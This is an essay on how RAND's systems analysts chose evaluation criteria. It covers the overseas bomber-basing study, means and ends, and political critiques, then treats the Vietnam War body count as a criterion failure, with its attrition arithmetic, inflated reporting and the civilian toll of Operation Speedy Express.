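The escort commander's test is a bad one for an admiral deciding how many convoys should sail. Similarly, the number of aircraft shot down was a poor measure of the value of guns on merchant ships in 1940 but a sensible one for guns used against suicide planes in 1945. A good record on one problem is therefore weak evidence that a criterion will work on another.

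The customer can also give the analyst the wrong problem. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to study which places were best for overseas bases in terms of terrain, climate and the like. Congress had authorized $3.5 billion for building air bases in the 1952 fiscal year, including $1.5 billion for overseas bases for the strategic bombers. But by Watts's account, the request looked so mechanical and tedious that Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND, nearly turned it down.

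The cost of building and running a base was a good criterion for the question the Air Force asked. It rightly favoured sites with firm ground, mild weather and local builders. Wohlstetter's team called these expenses locality costs, and distinguished them from costs that depend on how far a base is from the United States, from its targets and from the enemy. Two sites might cost the same to build on even though Soviet bombers could reach one much more easily. Wohlstetter realized that overseas bases would become more vulnerable as Soviet forces improved. An analyst could have found the cheapest site in every allied country without asking whether the bombers would survive there long enough to take off.

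## How did RAND's analysts think criteria should be chosen?

Wohlstetter had to consider the purpose of the bases, not just the Air Force's question, to see the danger to the bombers. Hitch and his colleagues had some advice on how to do this deliberately, but they made only modest claims for it. Hitch said in 1955 that after eight years of struggling with criteria, RAND had found rules about which criteria to avoid but few positive rules of general use.

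### Looking one level up

McKean required lower-level criteria to be consistent with higher-level ones, so the most general advice was to ask what purpose the customer's objective served and base the criterion on that purpose. In the convoy example, Hitch based the criterion on the flow of shipping. He thought an analyst could do this by recognizing the general features of the larger problem, without solving it.

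Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a lecture for a RAND course, drew the levels as a chain of objectives in which each is a means to the next:

… → Oᵢ₋₁ → Oᵢ → Oᵢ₊₁ → …

Suppose an interceptor's radar has to scan 70 degrees to each side, and such a radar is hard to build. An interceptor that turns more tightly could manage with a narrower scan, and better data from the ground might relax both requirements. If the interceptor's job is to protect a bomber base, missiles at the base might do it better than any interceptor. The radar engineer has to treat the 70 degrees as fixed to get any work done, but somebody higher up should be ready to change it.

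Considering a higher-level objective can also reverse a judgment. Wohlstetter had heard a proposal to make American bombers look vulnerable in a place where they were not, so that the enemy would waste bombs there. It would have cost over a billion dollars and, if it worked, saved bombers in a war. But the bombers' main purpose was to prevent war, and an enemy who thought he could destroy them might start one and hit American cities in the same attack.

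### Fixed budgets and new options

Since analysts can seldom compute the higher objective, those at RAND usually either fixed the budget and maximized what it could achieve, or fixed the task and minimized its cost. To choose between bigger bombers and refuelling in the air, Hitch suggested maximizing the target destruction that the strategic bomber force could achieve with the money available to it. He thought this choice had no major effects on air defence or international politics, so an analyst could treat it separately.

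An analyst who isn't sure of the right budget can try several. In the earlier invented example with a stock of 100 bombs, cheap bombers were better with 60 units to spend and jets were better with 200. The better choice changes at 125 units, where either force would deliver 50 bombs. The generals therefore only need to know whether their budget is likely to be above or below 125 units.

Analysts call an option dominant when it is best at every budget or in every kind of war. Hitch thought such options were rare, but that analysts could often invent something close. In *Uncertainties in Operations Research*, Hitch (1960) complained that operations researchers were too obsessed with optimizing. He thought that when System A does well in one contingency and badly in another, and System B does the reverse, it is more useful to devise a System C that does reasonably well in both than to choose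 perfectly between A and B.

The table shows how many targets different bomber forces would destroy. The first two rows come from a hypothetical case in Hitch's RAND lectures, and the third adds invented figures for a System C.

| Force | With overseas bases | Without overseas bases | Average if the chance of having bases is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A: depends on overseas bases | 100 | 20 | 92 |
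| System B: very long-range bombers | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System C: uses overseas bases but can manage without them | 90 | 45 | 85.5 |

A planner who wants the best average result should prefer A to B whenever the chance of having the bases is above 37.5 per cent, while one who wants the best result in the worst case should prefer B. System C might be a force that normally flies from overseas bases but can refuel in the air and attack from the United States. C isn't dominant, because a planner who was certain about the bases would do better with A or B. But planners who disagree about how safe the bases are, or how much risk to run, might all accept C.

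Hitch also recommended spending money to find out more. If nobody knows which of two missile guidance techniques will work better, the Air Force can keep developing both for a while. He thought delaying the choice in this way could save time as well as money, because development is cheap compared with buying a whole force of the wrong weapon.

### Showing the effects separately

When no option does well on every count, an analyst can report the effects separately and leave the choice to the customer. Hitch suggested that the analyst recommend System X for an Air Force meant to do A, and System Y for one meant to do B. McKean called this kind of work "consumers' research". A consumer magazine can report a car's price, safety and fuel consumption without telling readers how much to care about each.

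A good report shows effects the customer cares about, unlike the practice Hitch mocked of handing the customer a different answer for every criterion. Suppose three plans would each destroy 100 targets. Plan 1 costs $10 billion and loses 200 crews, Plan 2 costs $11 billion and loses 150, and Plan 3 costs $12 billion and loses 160. The analyst can discard Plan 3, which is worse than Plan 2 on both counts, and explain that choosing Plan 2 over Plan 1 means paying $20 million for each crew saved. A general could weigh that choice much more easily than he could decide between damage per pound of aircraft and damage per crew.

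Edward Quade, who had worked on the 1950 bombing study, was still recommending three decades later that analysts show effects separately. In *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives* (1981), he objected to combining effects into a weighted score because the weights are largely the analyst's own judgments of importance. Showing the effects separately leaves those judgments to the people responsible for them. But the analyst still decides which effects to show, so this doesn't help with an effect that nobody has noticed.

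### Where to put the bombers

The air base study is RAND's best example of analysts noticing such an effect. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, had planned to keep most of them in the United States in peacetime and to send the medium bombers overseas when war began. The programme for 1956 included about 1,600 medium B-47s, counting reconnaissance versions, and about 70 overseas bases for wartime. According to Watts, base planning had not yet allowed for the Soviet Union having many nuclear weapons. General Harold Maddux, who had asked RAND for the study, thought planners should consider bases on purely military grounds and bring in cost later.

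Wohlstetter persuaded two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz, to join him. They compared four schemes for using the bombers in wartime:

- fly from advanced overseas bases, close to the Soviet Union;
- fly from intermediate overseas bases, farther back;
- fly from the United States and refuel in the air;
- fly from the United States and refuel on the ground at overseas bases.

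Wohlstetter and colleagues examined how each scheme depended on the distances from the bases to the targets, to good entry points through Soviet defences, to American supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack.

Basing a wing of bombers overseas, close to its targets, saved fuel and flying time but added more than 50 per cent to the peacetime cost of basing it in the United States. Building and running an overseas refuelling base added only about 15 per cent. Refuelling in the air was the most expensive option. It tripled the cost of a B-47 force at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles, and many targets were farther than that from American bases. The team estimated that the total cost of a summer campaign against Soviet industry would be 3.2 times as high with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. Wohlstetter later attributed the difference to fuel being the cheapest and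 bulkiest part of the system. Slow freighters can carry it to ground refuelling bases in peacetime, but air refuelling requires aircraft to haul it long distances during the war.

The schemes also led to different routes. The shortest route from the United States to the Soviet Union is over the north, so Soviet commanders could concentrate their fighters there against bombers that refuelled only in the air. Bombers that stopped at bases farther south could enter from the south at night, when the team expected Soviet fighters to be fewer and less effective.

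The last of the four distances led to the most alarming results. The team estimated that a mass Soviet attack on American bases with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if the bases had too little warning to fly them away. With enough warning, losses would be below 20 per cent. Overseas bases would generally have too little warning, and a fairly small number of bombs could destroy most of the aircraft that had survived the attack on the United States.

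A rough calculation shows how accounting for bombers' survival changed the comparison. It assumes the Air Force has enough money to buy and run 1,000 B-47s in the United States if it spends nothing on getting them to their targets. The next table uses the team's figures for the extra cost of each scheme, and assumes that a surprise attack destroys 80 per cent of bombers overseas and 20 per cent of those at home.

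| Scheme | Bombers the money would buy | Bombers left after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operate from overseas bases | 667 | 133 |
| Fly from the United States, refuel in the air | 333 | 267 |
| Fly from the United States, refuel on the ground | 870 | 696 |

Before the attack, operating overseas looks twice as good as refuelling in the air, but afterwards it looks only half as good. Ground refuelling comes first both times, so on these figures it would have ranked first even without considering survival. But its lead over operating overseas grows from 30 per cent before the attack, which shorter flights might have offset, to more than fivefold afterwards. The table leaves out damage to the refuelling bases. Bombers would spend only a small fraction of their time there, and ground refuelling still came out well ahead when the team took that damage into account.

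Watts writes that survival emerged as the fundamental test while the team worked through many possible conflicts. He relies partly on Andrew Marshall, who was at RAND at the time and told him in 2016 that survival had become Wohlstetter's main criterion. Marshall was recalling events from more than sixty years earlier, and the 1954 report describes the aim as maximum striking power. The two accounts agree if striking power means what the force could still do after an attack.

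Wohlstetter thought survival alone would have been a bad criterion. He recalled that the team had used both the number of bombers surviving on the ground and the number of targets destroyed if the enemy never attacked the bases as intermediate tests. Bombers taken apart and buried under concrete in the Antarctic would pass the survival test, he argued, but would pose no threat to the Soviet Union. His broader test was the cheapest way to destroy a given set of targets despite both Soviet defences and Soviet attacks.

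Wohlstetter used another hypothetical case to show why it mattered who attacked first. An overseas force that struck first might destroy three-quarters of the Soviet strategic force. If the Soviet Union struck first, it might destroy three-quarters of the overseas force, and the remainder could retaliate only weakly. Such a force would look excellent in a study that assumed the United States would strike first, but it would give the Soviet Union a strong reason to attack.

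The Air Force adopted the study's recommendation to keep its bombers at home and refuel them on the ground overseas, though the team acknowledged that the Air Force's own programme was already moving toward that system. Quade, whom Watts cites, credited the study with saving a billion dollars in planned construction. The adoption and the savings show that the study was persuasive and useful, but no war ever tested its estimates.

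In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against ballistic missiles that arrived with essentially no warning. Such missiles seemed feasible for the Soviet Union by the end of the decade. They made the recommended defences obsolete, but analysts still had to ask what would survive a surprise attack.

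The test was also incomplete. Hitch cited the choice between American and overseas bases as a problem that could not be cleanly separated from higher-level ones, because overseas bases had political and strategic value beyond their use to the bombers. He thought analysts could study part of the problem if they were frank about what they left out. Wohlstetter was frank about this when he defended a later article. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he called the bases indispensable and explained that he had dealt with only one of their functions, supporting the deterrent force.

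### Means and ends

Wohlstetter's team could change the question because it didn't treat the Air Force's stated objective as final. Hitch (1960) generalized this approach in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, arguing that there is no essential difference between means and ends, or between the levels of the hierarchy they form. A cheap base is an end for the engineers who build it and a means for the bomber force, which is in turn a means of deterring an attack. An analyst can therefore examine high-level objectives as well as low-level ones. Hitch thought an analyst might often be unable to help at a low level without also helping at a high one.

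Wohlstetter had put the point as "One man's means is another man's objective." His example was the Air Force's plan for a nuclear-powered bomber, which limited the crew's radiation dose to 0.2 roentgens an hour. Meeting that limit required shielding that made the aircraft much heavier. But the limit assumed that crews would fly the bomber often in peacetime. If they flew a tenth as often, they could receive ten times the hourly dose for the same lifetime total. A designer had to accept the limit, but an analyst could ask whether that much peacetime flying was worth the extra weight.

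Hitch's advice largely holds even though some things are ends in themselves. People want to stay alive for its own sake, and if every objective were only a means to another, nobody would have a reason to choose anything. But the objectives given to analysts, such as a dose limit or a cheap base, are rarely final ends. Even final ends may conflict, and then somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

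A more practical worry is that analysts who revise the customer's objective will substitute their own. Hitch left them a lot of freedom, since he wanted them to be free of dogma and of false hopes that some outside authority would settle the matter. Quade's procedure offers some protection. The analyst starts with a tentative objective, works out the consequences of pursuing it, and asks the decision-maker whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the objective has to change.

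In Quade's example, an official asks where to put a new medical centre. The real aim may be better health in the district, and several neighbourhood clinics or a screening programme might achieve more for the same money. Quade thought that vague objectives were an advantage at the start, because a precise objective adopted too early might be wrong and hard to change. He considered choosing the wrong objective far more serious than choosing a slightly inferior option.

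### Can there be a theory of criteria?

All this advice depends on somebody noticing what a criterion leaves out. Hitch hoped that theory would eventually help. In his 1956 comment on Koopman, he said that analysts already had enough pieces of a theory to distinguish good criteria from very bad ones in many cases. He argued from the history of other sciences that good theory develops only out of bad theory, so analysts should start theorizing even if their first attempts were poor.

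Six decades later, Watts concluded that nobody had yet found a general method for choosing criteria. He thought every case was unique because the right choice depended on its goals, costs, data, politics and available time. He agreed with the economist James Schlesinger, who wrote in a 1967 RAND paper that measures of merit for higher-order problems would keep an "irreducibly subjective element".

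Watts's evidence is a series of cases in which quite different criteria mattered, including the Battle of the Atlantic, the bombing of Germany and the economic rise of the West. He admits that he didn't choose them at random, but argues that he only needs to show that some cases require very different criteria. Such cases rule out a single criterion for everything, which Hitch and McKean had already rejected in 1960, but they don't rule out a general method, because one method can lead to different criteria in different cases. For example, asking about the aim at the next level up leads to cargo delivered as the criterion for convoys, and to a force that can retaliate as the criterion for air bases.

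Watts's claim that judgment will always be necessary is better supported. An analyst can't use the rule about the next level to decide how many levels to consider, or which of a base's many effects matter at those levels. Quade and Boucher (1968) were later no more hopeful about finding a formula. In *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, a book that grew out of RAND's courses, they listed among the limitations of analysis the fact that measures of effectiveness are inevitably approximate.

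The existing theory is more useful for rejecting criteria than for finding them. Analysts can use it to prove that a ratio will be misleading when the scale varies, or that a department's test conflicts with the firm's profits once someone has described the spillover. Wohlstetter could not have learned from it that he should consider Soviet bombers. Hitch's hope therefore seems reasonable if he was hoping for fewer bad criteria, but too optimistic if he was hoping for a procedure that could replace judgment.

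### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on ends

Some political scientists doubted that analysts should start from objectives. Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that people who disagree about ends can often agree on a policy. Liberals and conservatives in Congress, for instance, could both vote to extend old-age insurance, the liberals to strengthen federal welfare programmes and the conservatives to weaken unions' demands for private pensions. If officials had to settle their objectives first, they might never act. Lindblom thought administrators usually do better by comparing policies that differ slightly from the present one, and that agreement on a policy is often the only practical test of whether it is good.

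He even quoted Hitch in support. Hitch had written in 1957 that analysts' special competence shrinks by an order of magnitude with each higher level of decision they try to address. This is in some tension with Hitch's 1960 paper, which encouraged analysts to address higher-level decisions, though he may have thought they had to try anyway.

Aaron Wildavsky applied a similar argument to government budgets in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). Legislators can compromise over a few million dollars more or less for a programme much more easily than over what the programme is for, or whether it matters more than another. Making them state and rank their objectives could therefore create conflicts they had avoided. This directly challenged programme budgeting, which Hitch had introduced at the Pentagon.

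The analysts conceded much of this. Quade wrote that in politics it is often much easier to agree on an action or programme than on a goal, unless the goal is vague. Some of RAND's remedies don't require agreement on goals. A report that shows effects separately can serve people who weigh them differently. An option like System C may be acceptable to all of them for different reasons, much as in Lindblom's example of old-age insurance.

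RAND's analysts replied that avoiding the question of objectives doesn't remove the conflict between them. Hitch said in 1955 that a clever debate or essay could conceal conflicting aims, but a clever opponent could still reveal them. Quade added that two aims may lead an organization to build quite different things, even when both serve the same broad purpose. He borrowed Wohlstetter's example of traffic police, who should hide if they want to catch as many speeders as possible but be as visible as possible if they want to prevent accidents. A city council could agree to hire more police without discussing which aim it preferred, but someone would still have to decide where the officers should park.

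Lindblom's case is strongest when policies change in small steps and people can see the results, because they can then correct mistakes without ever agreeing on what they want. Welfare programmes often meet these conditions. Bomber basing did not, because a surprise nuclear attack would have left the Air Force no second chance to move its bombers. Agreement was also a poor test of basing policy, since in 1951 Congress and the Air Force agreed on building overseas bases without having established whether the bombers would survive on them.

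## How did the body count become a measure of the war in Vietnam?

Unlike the officers who planned bomber bases for a war that never came, American commanders in Vietnam had plenty of results to look at, because their troops fought every day. But the commanders found it hard to tell whether the results meant they were winning.

The United States was defending the government of South Vietnam against the Viet Cong (southern insurgents) and the North Vietnamese Army. The war usually had no front line to follow on a map. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a history of the war, notes that the Americans relied heavily on statistics because progress in a guerrilla war seldom meant capturing important cities.

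The American strategy made the body count, the reported number of enemy dead, especially important. Washington never let its army launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or of Laos, through which North Vietnamese troops travelled south. General William Westmoreland, who ran the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV) from 1964 to 1968, therefore put much of his hope in attrition, or wearing down the enemy's forces inside South Vietnam. With enough troops, he expected to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. *Crossover Points*, an article on a veterans' website, quotes a critic who compared this to killing a tree by plucking its leaves faster than new ones could sprout. Commanders needed the body count to judge how close they were to that point.

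### The arithmetic of attrition

Let R be the number of men the enemy recruits in South Vietnam in a year, I the number who arrive from the North, and L the number he loses. His strength then changes by

R + I − L

and he passes the crossover point when L is greater than R + I. MACV couldn't observe L directly. By 1967 it took the body count B, added 35 men for every 100 bodies to allow for wounded men who would die later or never fight again, and then added prisoners P and defectors D:

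L = 1.35B + P + D

The table applies this to official figures that the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office compiled in a January 1968 study. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints that study along with the rest of the office's regular reports on the war.

| | 1966 | 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Body count | 55,500 | 88,100 |
| Allowance for the wounded | 19,700 | 30,900 |
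| Prisoners and defectors | 15,500 | 23,700 |
| Total losses | 90,700 | 142,700 |
| Recruits and arrivals from the North | 172,500 | 122,000 |
| Losses minus replacements | −81,800 | 20,700 |

On these figures, the enemy gained far more men than it lost in 1966 but passed the crossover point in 1967. Westmoreland had told President Johnson in April 1967 that the allies seemed to have reached that point in March, except in the two northernmost provinces.

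The 1967 margin of 20,700 would disappear if just over one in six of the reported dead were not enemy soldiers. The margin also depended on R and I, which were at least as uncertain as the body count. The analysts thought the data on arrivals from the North were incomplete after June, so they doubled the first-half figure.

The figures also didn't agree with each other. A net loss of 20,700 men should have reduced the enemy's strength by that number, but MACV's strength estimates fell by 59,300, from 283,900 to 224,600. MACV had reasons to prefer low estimates. *The War in Numbers* reports that in the summer of 1967, MACV's analysts and the CIA found that even the lowest defensible estimate was well over 400,000, counting part-time militias and political workers, when the official total was 297,000. Westmoreland and his deputy, Creighton Abrams, worried about how the press would react and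 suggested leaving out the militias. In October MACV dropped both militias and political workers. This change of definition cut its total from 295,840 to 235,852, a drop of about 60,000 and nearly three times the year's net loss in the table.

The crossover would also have had to last, since at 20,700 a year a force of 224,600 would take almost eleven years to disappear. Westmoreland didn't need to kill everyone, because the enemy's leaders might give up long before then, but he could not tell from a count of the dead when they would. In a 1966 memo in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was already advising that even many more than 470,000 American troops would not kill enough of the enemy to break its morale as long as it thought it could outwait the Americans.

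### An enemy who could decline to fight

Attrition also depended on American commanders being able to raise L by fighting harder. The Systems Analysis office doubted that they could. In a May 1967 article in another of Thayer's volumes, its analysts classified 56 fights from 1966, each involving an American platoon or larger unit. In 44 of them, or 79 per cent, the enemy had the advantage of surprise, usually because he had attacked an American position, ambushed a moving unit or met troops as they landed.

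The analysts then looked at official reports on 77 American operations, which gave enough detail to classify only 38 per cent of the enemy's 9,458 dead and captured. Of those classified, excluding losses to aircraft, artillery and mines, 62 per cent were killed or captured in fights that the enemy had sought. The unclassified cases might have differed, but the result was consistent with the earlier evidence and with a separate Army study, which found that the enemy started 88 per cent of fights.

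Because the enemy started most of the fights, he could reduce his losses by starting fewer. Suppose that the 62 per cent figure applied to all the dead in 1967 and that the enemy had started half as many fights. The body count would have fallen by 31 per cent, to about 61,000, and total losses to about 106,000. Losses would then have been below the 122,000 replacements, so the enemy could have reversed the crossover without any extra recruits.

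In September 1968 the office reported that the number of enemy attacks accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in both American and enemy deaths, while the tempo of allied operations had little or no relationship to either. This fits the earlier findings, but it is limited evidence that the enemy controlled the pace of the war, because a large battle adds to both attacks and deaths whoever controls the pace. The office also estimated that the enemy had enough manpower to continue for at least three more years, even at the very high loss rates of early 1968.

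### How a figure reached Washington

Soldiers who had just been in a fight reported the body count to a company commander. His figures went up through battalion, brigade and division to MACV, and from there to Washington and the press.

An honest count of enemy dead would often have been too low. In November 1967 the Systems Analysis office listed the obstacles to counting: the enemy worked hard to carry away his dead, jungle and swamp hid bodies, snipers made searching dangerous, and artillery and aircraft killed men where nobody could go and look. These problems gave units a good reason to estimate, and an estimate is easy to inflate. The office added that there was strong pressure to exaggerate the count when it made a battle look unfavourable.

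Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, led a battalion in Vietnam. *The War in Numbers* quotes him as saying that his superiors would radio after a battle to ask for his body count. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say something like 250 to get rid of them.

Errors could also build up without anyone inventing a number. In a made-up case, two platoons find ten bodies, three of them farmers. Both platoons count the four bodies that lie between them, so their reports add up to 14. The company commander adds five for blood trails leading into the jungle. The artillery claims six more, some of whom the platoons have already counted. The division reports 25 dead, MACV adds nine for the wounded, and officials in Washington read that the enemy has lost 34 men. Soldiers have found the bodies of only seven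 enemy fighters. The enemy's real loss could be closer to seven or to 34, and the officials have no way to tell which.

The allowance for the wounded was uncertain too. MACV first added 28 men for every 100 bodies and the Systems Analysis office added 50, but both later settled on 35. A 1967 letter to Johnson, which the State Department later published, argued that the military's intelligence staff assumed too few wounded. The staff replied that the count of dead surely already included many wounded men who had died near the battlefield.

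The most serious problem was that civilians could be counted as enemy dead, because many guerrillas wore no uniform. Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy* cites Philip Caputo, a former Marine officer, for the rule of thumb that anyone dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong. The figures for prisoners suggest how inaccurate such a rule could be. The Systems Analysis office at first listed 185 enemy captured per week in 1966, then learned that this included everyone the allies had detained, some of them innocent civilians. When it counted only prisoners of war in camps, the figure fell to about 40. Officials could question a prisoner and correct the record, but they had no similar check on the dead.

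### Why commanders wanted high counts

A low count could damage an officer's chances of promotion. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, which draws largely on the historian Greg Daddis, points out that officers usually held field commands for only six or twelve months. Building roads or winning support for the government took much longer, but an aggressive commander could raise his body count within weeks.

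In a 1970 Army study of professional standards, junior officers said that some superiors had set body-count quotas and ordered them to go out and recount until they had enough bodies. Most of the young combat officers said that nobody in the field believed the count. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who wrote that many commanders made false reports to avoid losing their commands.

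Ranking units by body count makes this worse, because an honest commander competes with dishonest ones. If two battalions each kill ten enemy soldiers but one reports 25, a general who sees only the reports will think the honest commander is doing badly. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, didn't give in to this pressure. HistoryNet quotes him as telling an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". He later became the Army's chief of staff, so indifference to the count didn't always ruin a career.

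### How wrong was the count?

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had served two tours in Vietnam and become a political scientist, surveyed the Army's generals in 1974. According to Jones (2026), he sent 60 questions to 173 generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. About 64 per cent replied. Of those who replied, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio (enemy dead divided by one's own dead) a misleading way to estimate progress.

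The generals who didn't reply might have thought differently, but even if all of them had trusted the count, 39 per cent of the whole group would still have called it often inflated. The generals had little reason to discredit a war they had helped to run, although by 1974 some may have wanted to explain why it had gone badly. The survey doesn't show how large the inflation was, since "often inflated" could mean by a tenth or by a factor of three.

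The Systems Analysis office tried to estimate enemy deaths from captured records, such as strength reports, notebooks and accounts of meals served. If a 300-man unit listed 12 men killed in three months, it had lost 1.33 per cent of its strength per month. The analysts averaged such rates and applied them to MACV's estimates of total enemy strength.

MACV had already used 70 documents to estimate that about 58,000 enemy were killed in 1966, slightly more than the body count of 55,500. The Systems Analysis office found that MACV had treated every document as covering one month, when some covered six or more. Correcting this and using updated strength figures reduced the estimate to about 44,000, a fifth below the body count. Even the lower estimate assumed that guerrillas and supply troops died at the same rate as combat soldiers, which the office doubted.

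In January 1968 the office used 84 documents to estimate that 127,400 enemy soldiers had died in action from 1965 to 1967, compared with a body count of 179,100. By this estimate, 29 per cent of the reported dead did not exist or were not enemy soldiers. The analysts suggested that the excess came from double counting, faulty counts and the inclusion of civilians whom the Viet Cong had forced to carry supplies. In October they used 136 documents, extended the period to June 1968 and estimated 138,100 killed, about half the official count.

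The two studies differ partly because the January one left out documents that showed a unit losing nobody, which made its death rates too high. The October estimate is better in this respect, but its rate for guerrillas still rested on only 12 documents. The records also listed about 21,000 more men missing or captured than the allies held as prisoners. Some had probably deserted, but others may have died in bombing and never been found by their own side.

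Historians have judged the total less harshly. Askonas thinks MACV's overall estimates were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. *The War in Numbers* accepts that officers exaggerated wildly, but argues that enemy soldiers who died where no American could count them at least roughly balanced this out. If 100 enemy soldiers died and American troops found 50 bodies but reported 100, the report would overstate the number of bodies found but give the correct number of deaths.

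The chapter compares the American claim of 851,000 communist soldiers killed from 1965 to 1972 with Hanoi's later figure of 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. Hanoi's figure makes a gross American overstatement less likely but can't rule it out, because it is rough and covers a longer period and all causes of death. MACV's other estimates also give the historians some support. If the enemy took in 413,800 men from 1965 to 1967 and grew by only 53,600, it must have lost about 360,000 in some way, compared with official losses of about 289,000. But disease and desertion could account for many of the 360,000, and the recruitment estimates were poor.

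The captured records therefore conflict with the historians' view. The national count may have been close to the number of enemy soldiers killed, or twice that number. Even an error of 15 or 20 per cent was about enough to change the conclusion about whether the enemy had passed the crossover point in 1967.

### Operation Speedy Express

National totals can hide enormous errors in particular places. From December 1968 to May 1969, the U.S. Ninth Infantry Division fought Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a rice-growing region south of Saigon where nearly six million people lived. Major General Julian Ewell commanded the division until April. Turse (2008), in *A My Lai a Month*, reports that the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans. That ratio was about 41 to one, compared with a usual American ratio of about ten to one.

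The division captured only 748 weapons, or one for every 15 people it reported killing. Captured weapons are a useful check on a body count because a unit has to hand in the weapons it claims. When *Newsweek* asked about the disparity in 1971, MACV replied that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas and that helicopters had done much of the killing, often at night. Some guerrillas probably were unarmed, and helicopter crews can't easily collect rifles in the dark, but they also have trouble telling guerrillas from civilians in those conditions.

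Differences between the division's battalions make a general shortage of enemy weapons an even less convincing explanation. Edwin Deagle, second in command of one of the ten infantry battalions, calculated that his battalion had captured 40 per cent of the weapons taken by the division. If he was right, it captured about six times as many as the other battalions did on average.

A soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" had given Westmoreland another explanation in a May 1970 letter. He said troops shot anyone who ran, helicopters hovered over farmers until they panicked, and commanders shelled villages after falsely declaring contact with the enemy. Units explained missing weapons by saying they had fallen into canals, even in the dry season, when many of the canals were empty.

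The sergeant guessed that the four battalions of his brigade killed 1,200 to 1,500 people a month. This looks too high, since four-tenths of the division's official total would be only about 730 a month. But in making his charge he counted only a tenth of those deaths as murders, or 120 to 150 a month, and he thought the real share was much larger. Other evidence supports his claim that many of the victims were civilians. *Newsweek*'s reporters found that one provincial hospital had treated 1,882 civilians with war injuries during the operation, and that American fire had wounded 76 per cent of them. Louis Janowski, an adviser in the Delta, wrote in 1970 that if 8 per cent of the people in an area were Viet Cong, about 8 per cent of those killed by certain helicopter missions were too.

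Colonel Ira Hunt, who served as a brigade commander and as Ewell's chief of staff, denied in 2006 that pressure for a high count had led troops to kill civilians. He and Ewell had earlier written that the division was not obsessed with the count. Several of their officers told Turse otherwise. They spoke more than 35 years after the events, but their accounts match the letters and reports from the time.

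Estimates of the civilian toll vary. The National Liberation Front, the Viet Cong's political organization, accused the division of killing 3,000 people in the first four months, most of them old people, women and children. An American official told *Newsweek* that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians. The Army's inspector general later estimated between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties, a term that can include the wounded.

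If everyone in the inspector general's figure had died and the division had counted them all as enemy dead, civilians would make up 46 to 64 per cent of its body count. That would still leave 3,900 to 5,900 reported enemy dead, or five to eight for every captured weapon. Civilian deaths may therefore explain much, but not all, of the disparity. The rest could be due to unarmed guerrillas, weapons that nobody recovered, or reported deaths that never happened.

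### Three different failures

People who call the body count a bad measure may mean that it was false, that it measured the wrong thing, or that it made soldiers behave worse. All three criticisms are true, and the problems need different remedies.

Schwarzkopf made up the count of 250. If he had done so without changing how his battalion fought, the harm would have been misleading his superiors. Independent inspectors, or a rule that let commanders answer "unknown", might have prevented the false report.

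Even an accurate count could have misled Westmoreland. The American aim was a South Vietnamese government that could survive, and enemy deaths were at most a means to it. They sometimes helped, as when heavy losses in early 1968 badly weakened the communists and the government then regained much of the countryside. But Askonas notes that battered Viet Cong units often had only to wait for most of the American troops to leave before resuming their work. Judging the war by enemy deaths was therefore an example of the criterion problem that Hitch and McKean described.

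The pressure for a high count also changed what soldiers did, beyond what they reported. An anonymous Army reviewer who examined the sergeant's charges in 1970 wrote that when careers, leave and medals depended on the count, officers would feel an almost irresistible pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy. A farmer could then be shot to raise the count, and not only misreported as a guerrilla after he was dead.

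Even if soldiers had identified the dead perfectly, removing the reward for shooting farmers, the body count would still have distorted commanders' decisions. Suppose a battalion can either guard ten villages for a month and kill five guerrillas, or sweep through the jungle and kill 20 but leave the villages unprotected. If superiors judge the commander by an accurate body count, he will choose the jungle, even if guarding the villages would do more for the government. One of Kinnard's generals shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

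Askonas links the field reports to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. He argues that the count would have remained a valuable measure of progress if MACV could have collected it in complete secrecy. Secrecy would have removed the motives to lie and to kill people to raise the count. But Westmoreland still would not have known whether the deaths were bringing the war closer to an end, or had control over an enemy that could stop fighting when its losses rose.

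Officials responsible for winning over the population in the Delta were furious with the Ninth Division because they thought its methods had undone years of work. Abrams, who had succeeded Westmoreland at MACV, gave Ewell a larger command in April 1969, before Speedy Express ended.

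## Was systems analysis to blame for the body count?

The body count was one of the most notorious criterion errors in military history, and critics have often blamed it on McNamara and the analysts he brought to the Pentagon, many of them former RAND colleagues of Hitch and McKean. The analysts deserve some of the blame, but less than these critics suggest. They didn't introduce the body count or command the troops who made it, and some of them attacked the strategy behind it. But those attacks began late, and at times the analysts too judged armies by the number of enemy dead.

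### From RAND to the Pentagon

When McNamara became defense secretary in 1961, he made Hitch his comptroller, in charge of the department's budget. Until then each service had drawn up its own budget, divided into items such as pay, construction and equipment. Hitch introduced program budgeting, formally the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System, which grouped spending by purpose and projected its cost several years ahead. The budget now listed the Air Force's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines together as ways to deter a nuclear attack, so McNamara could ask which did it more cheaply.

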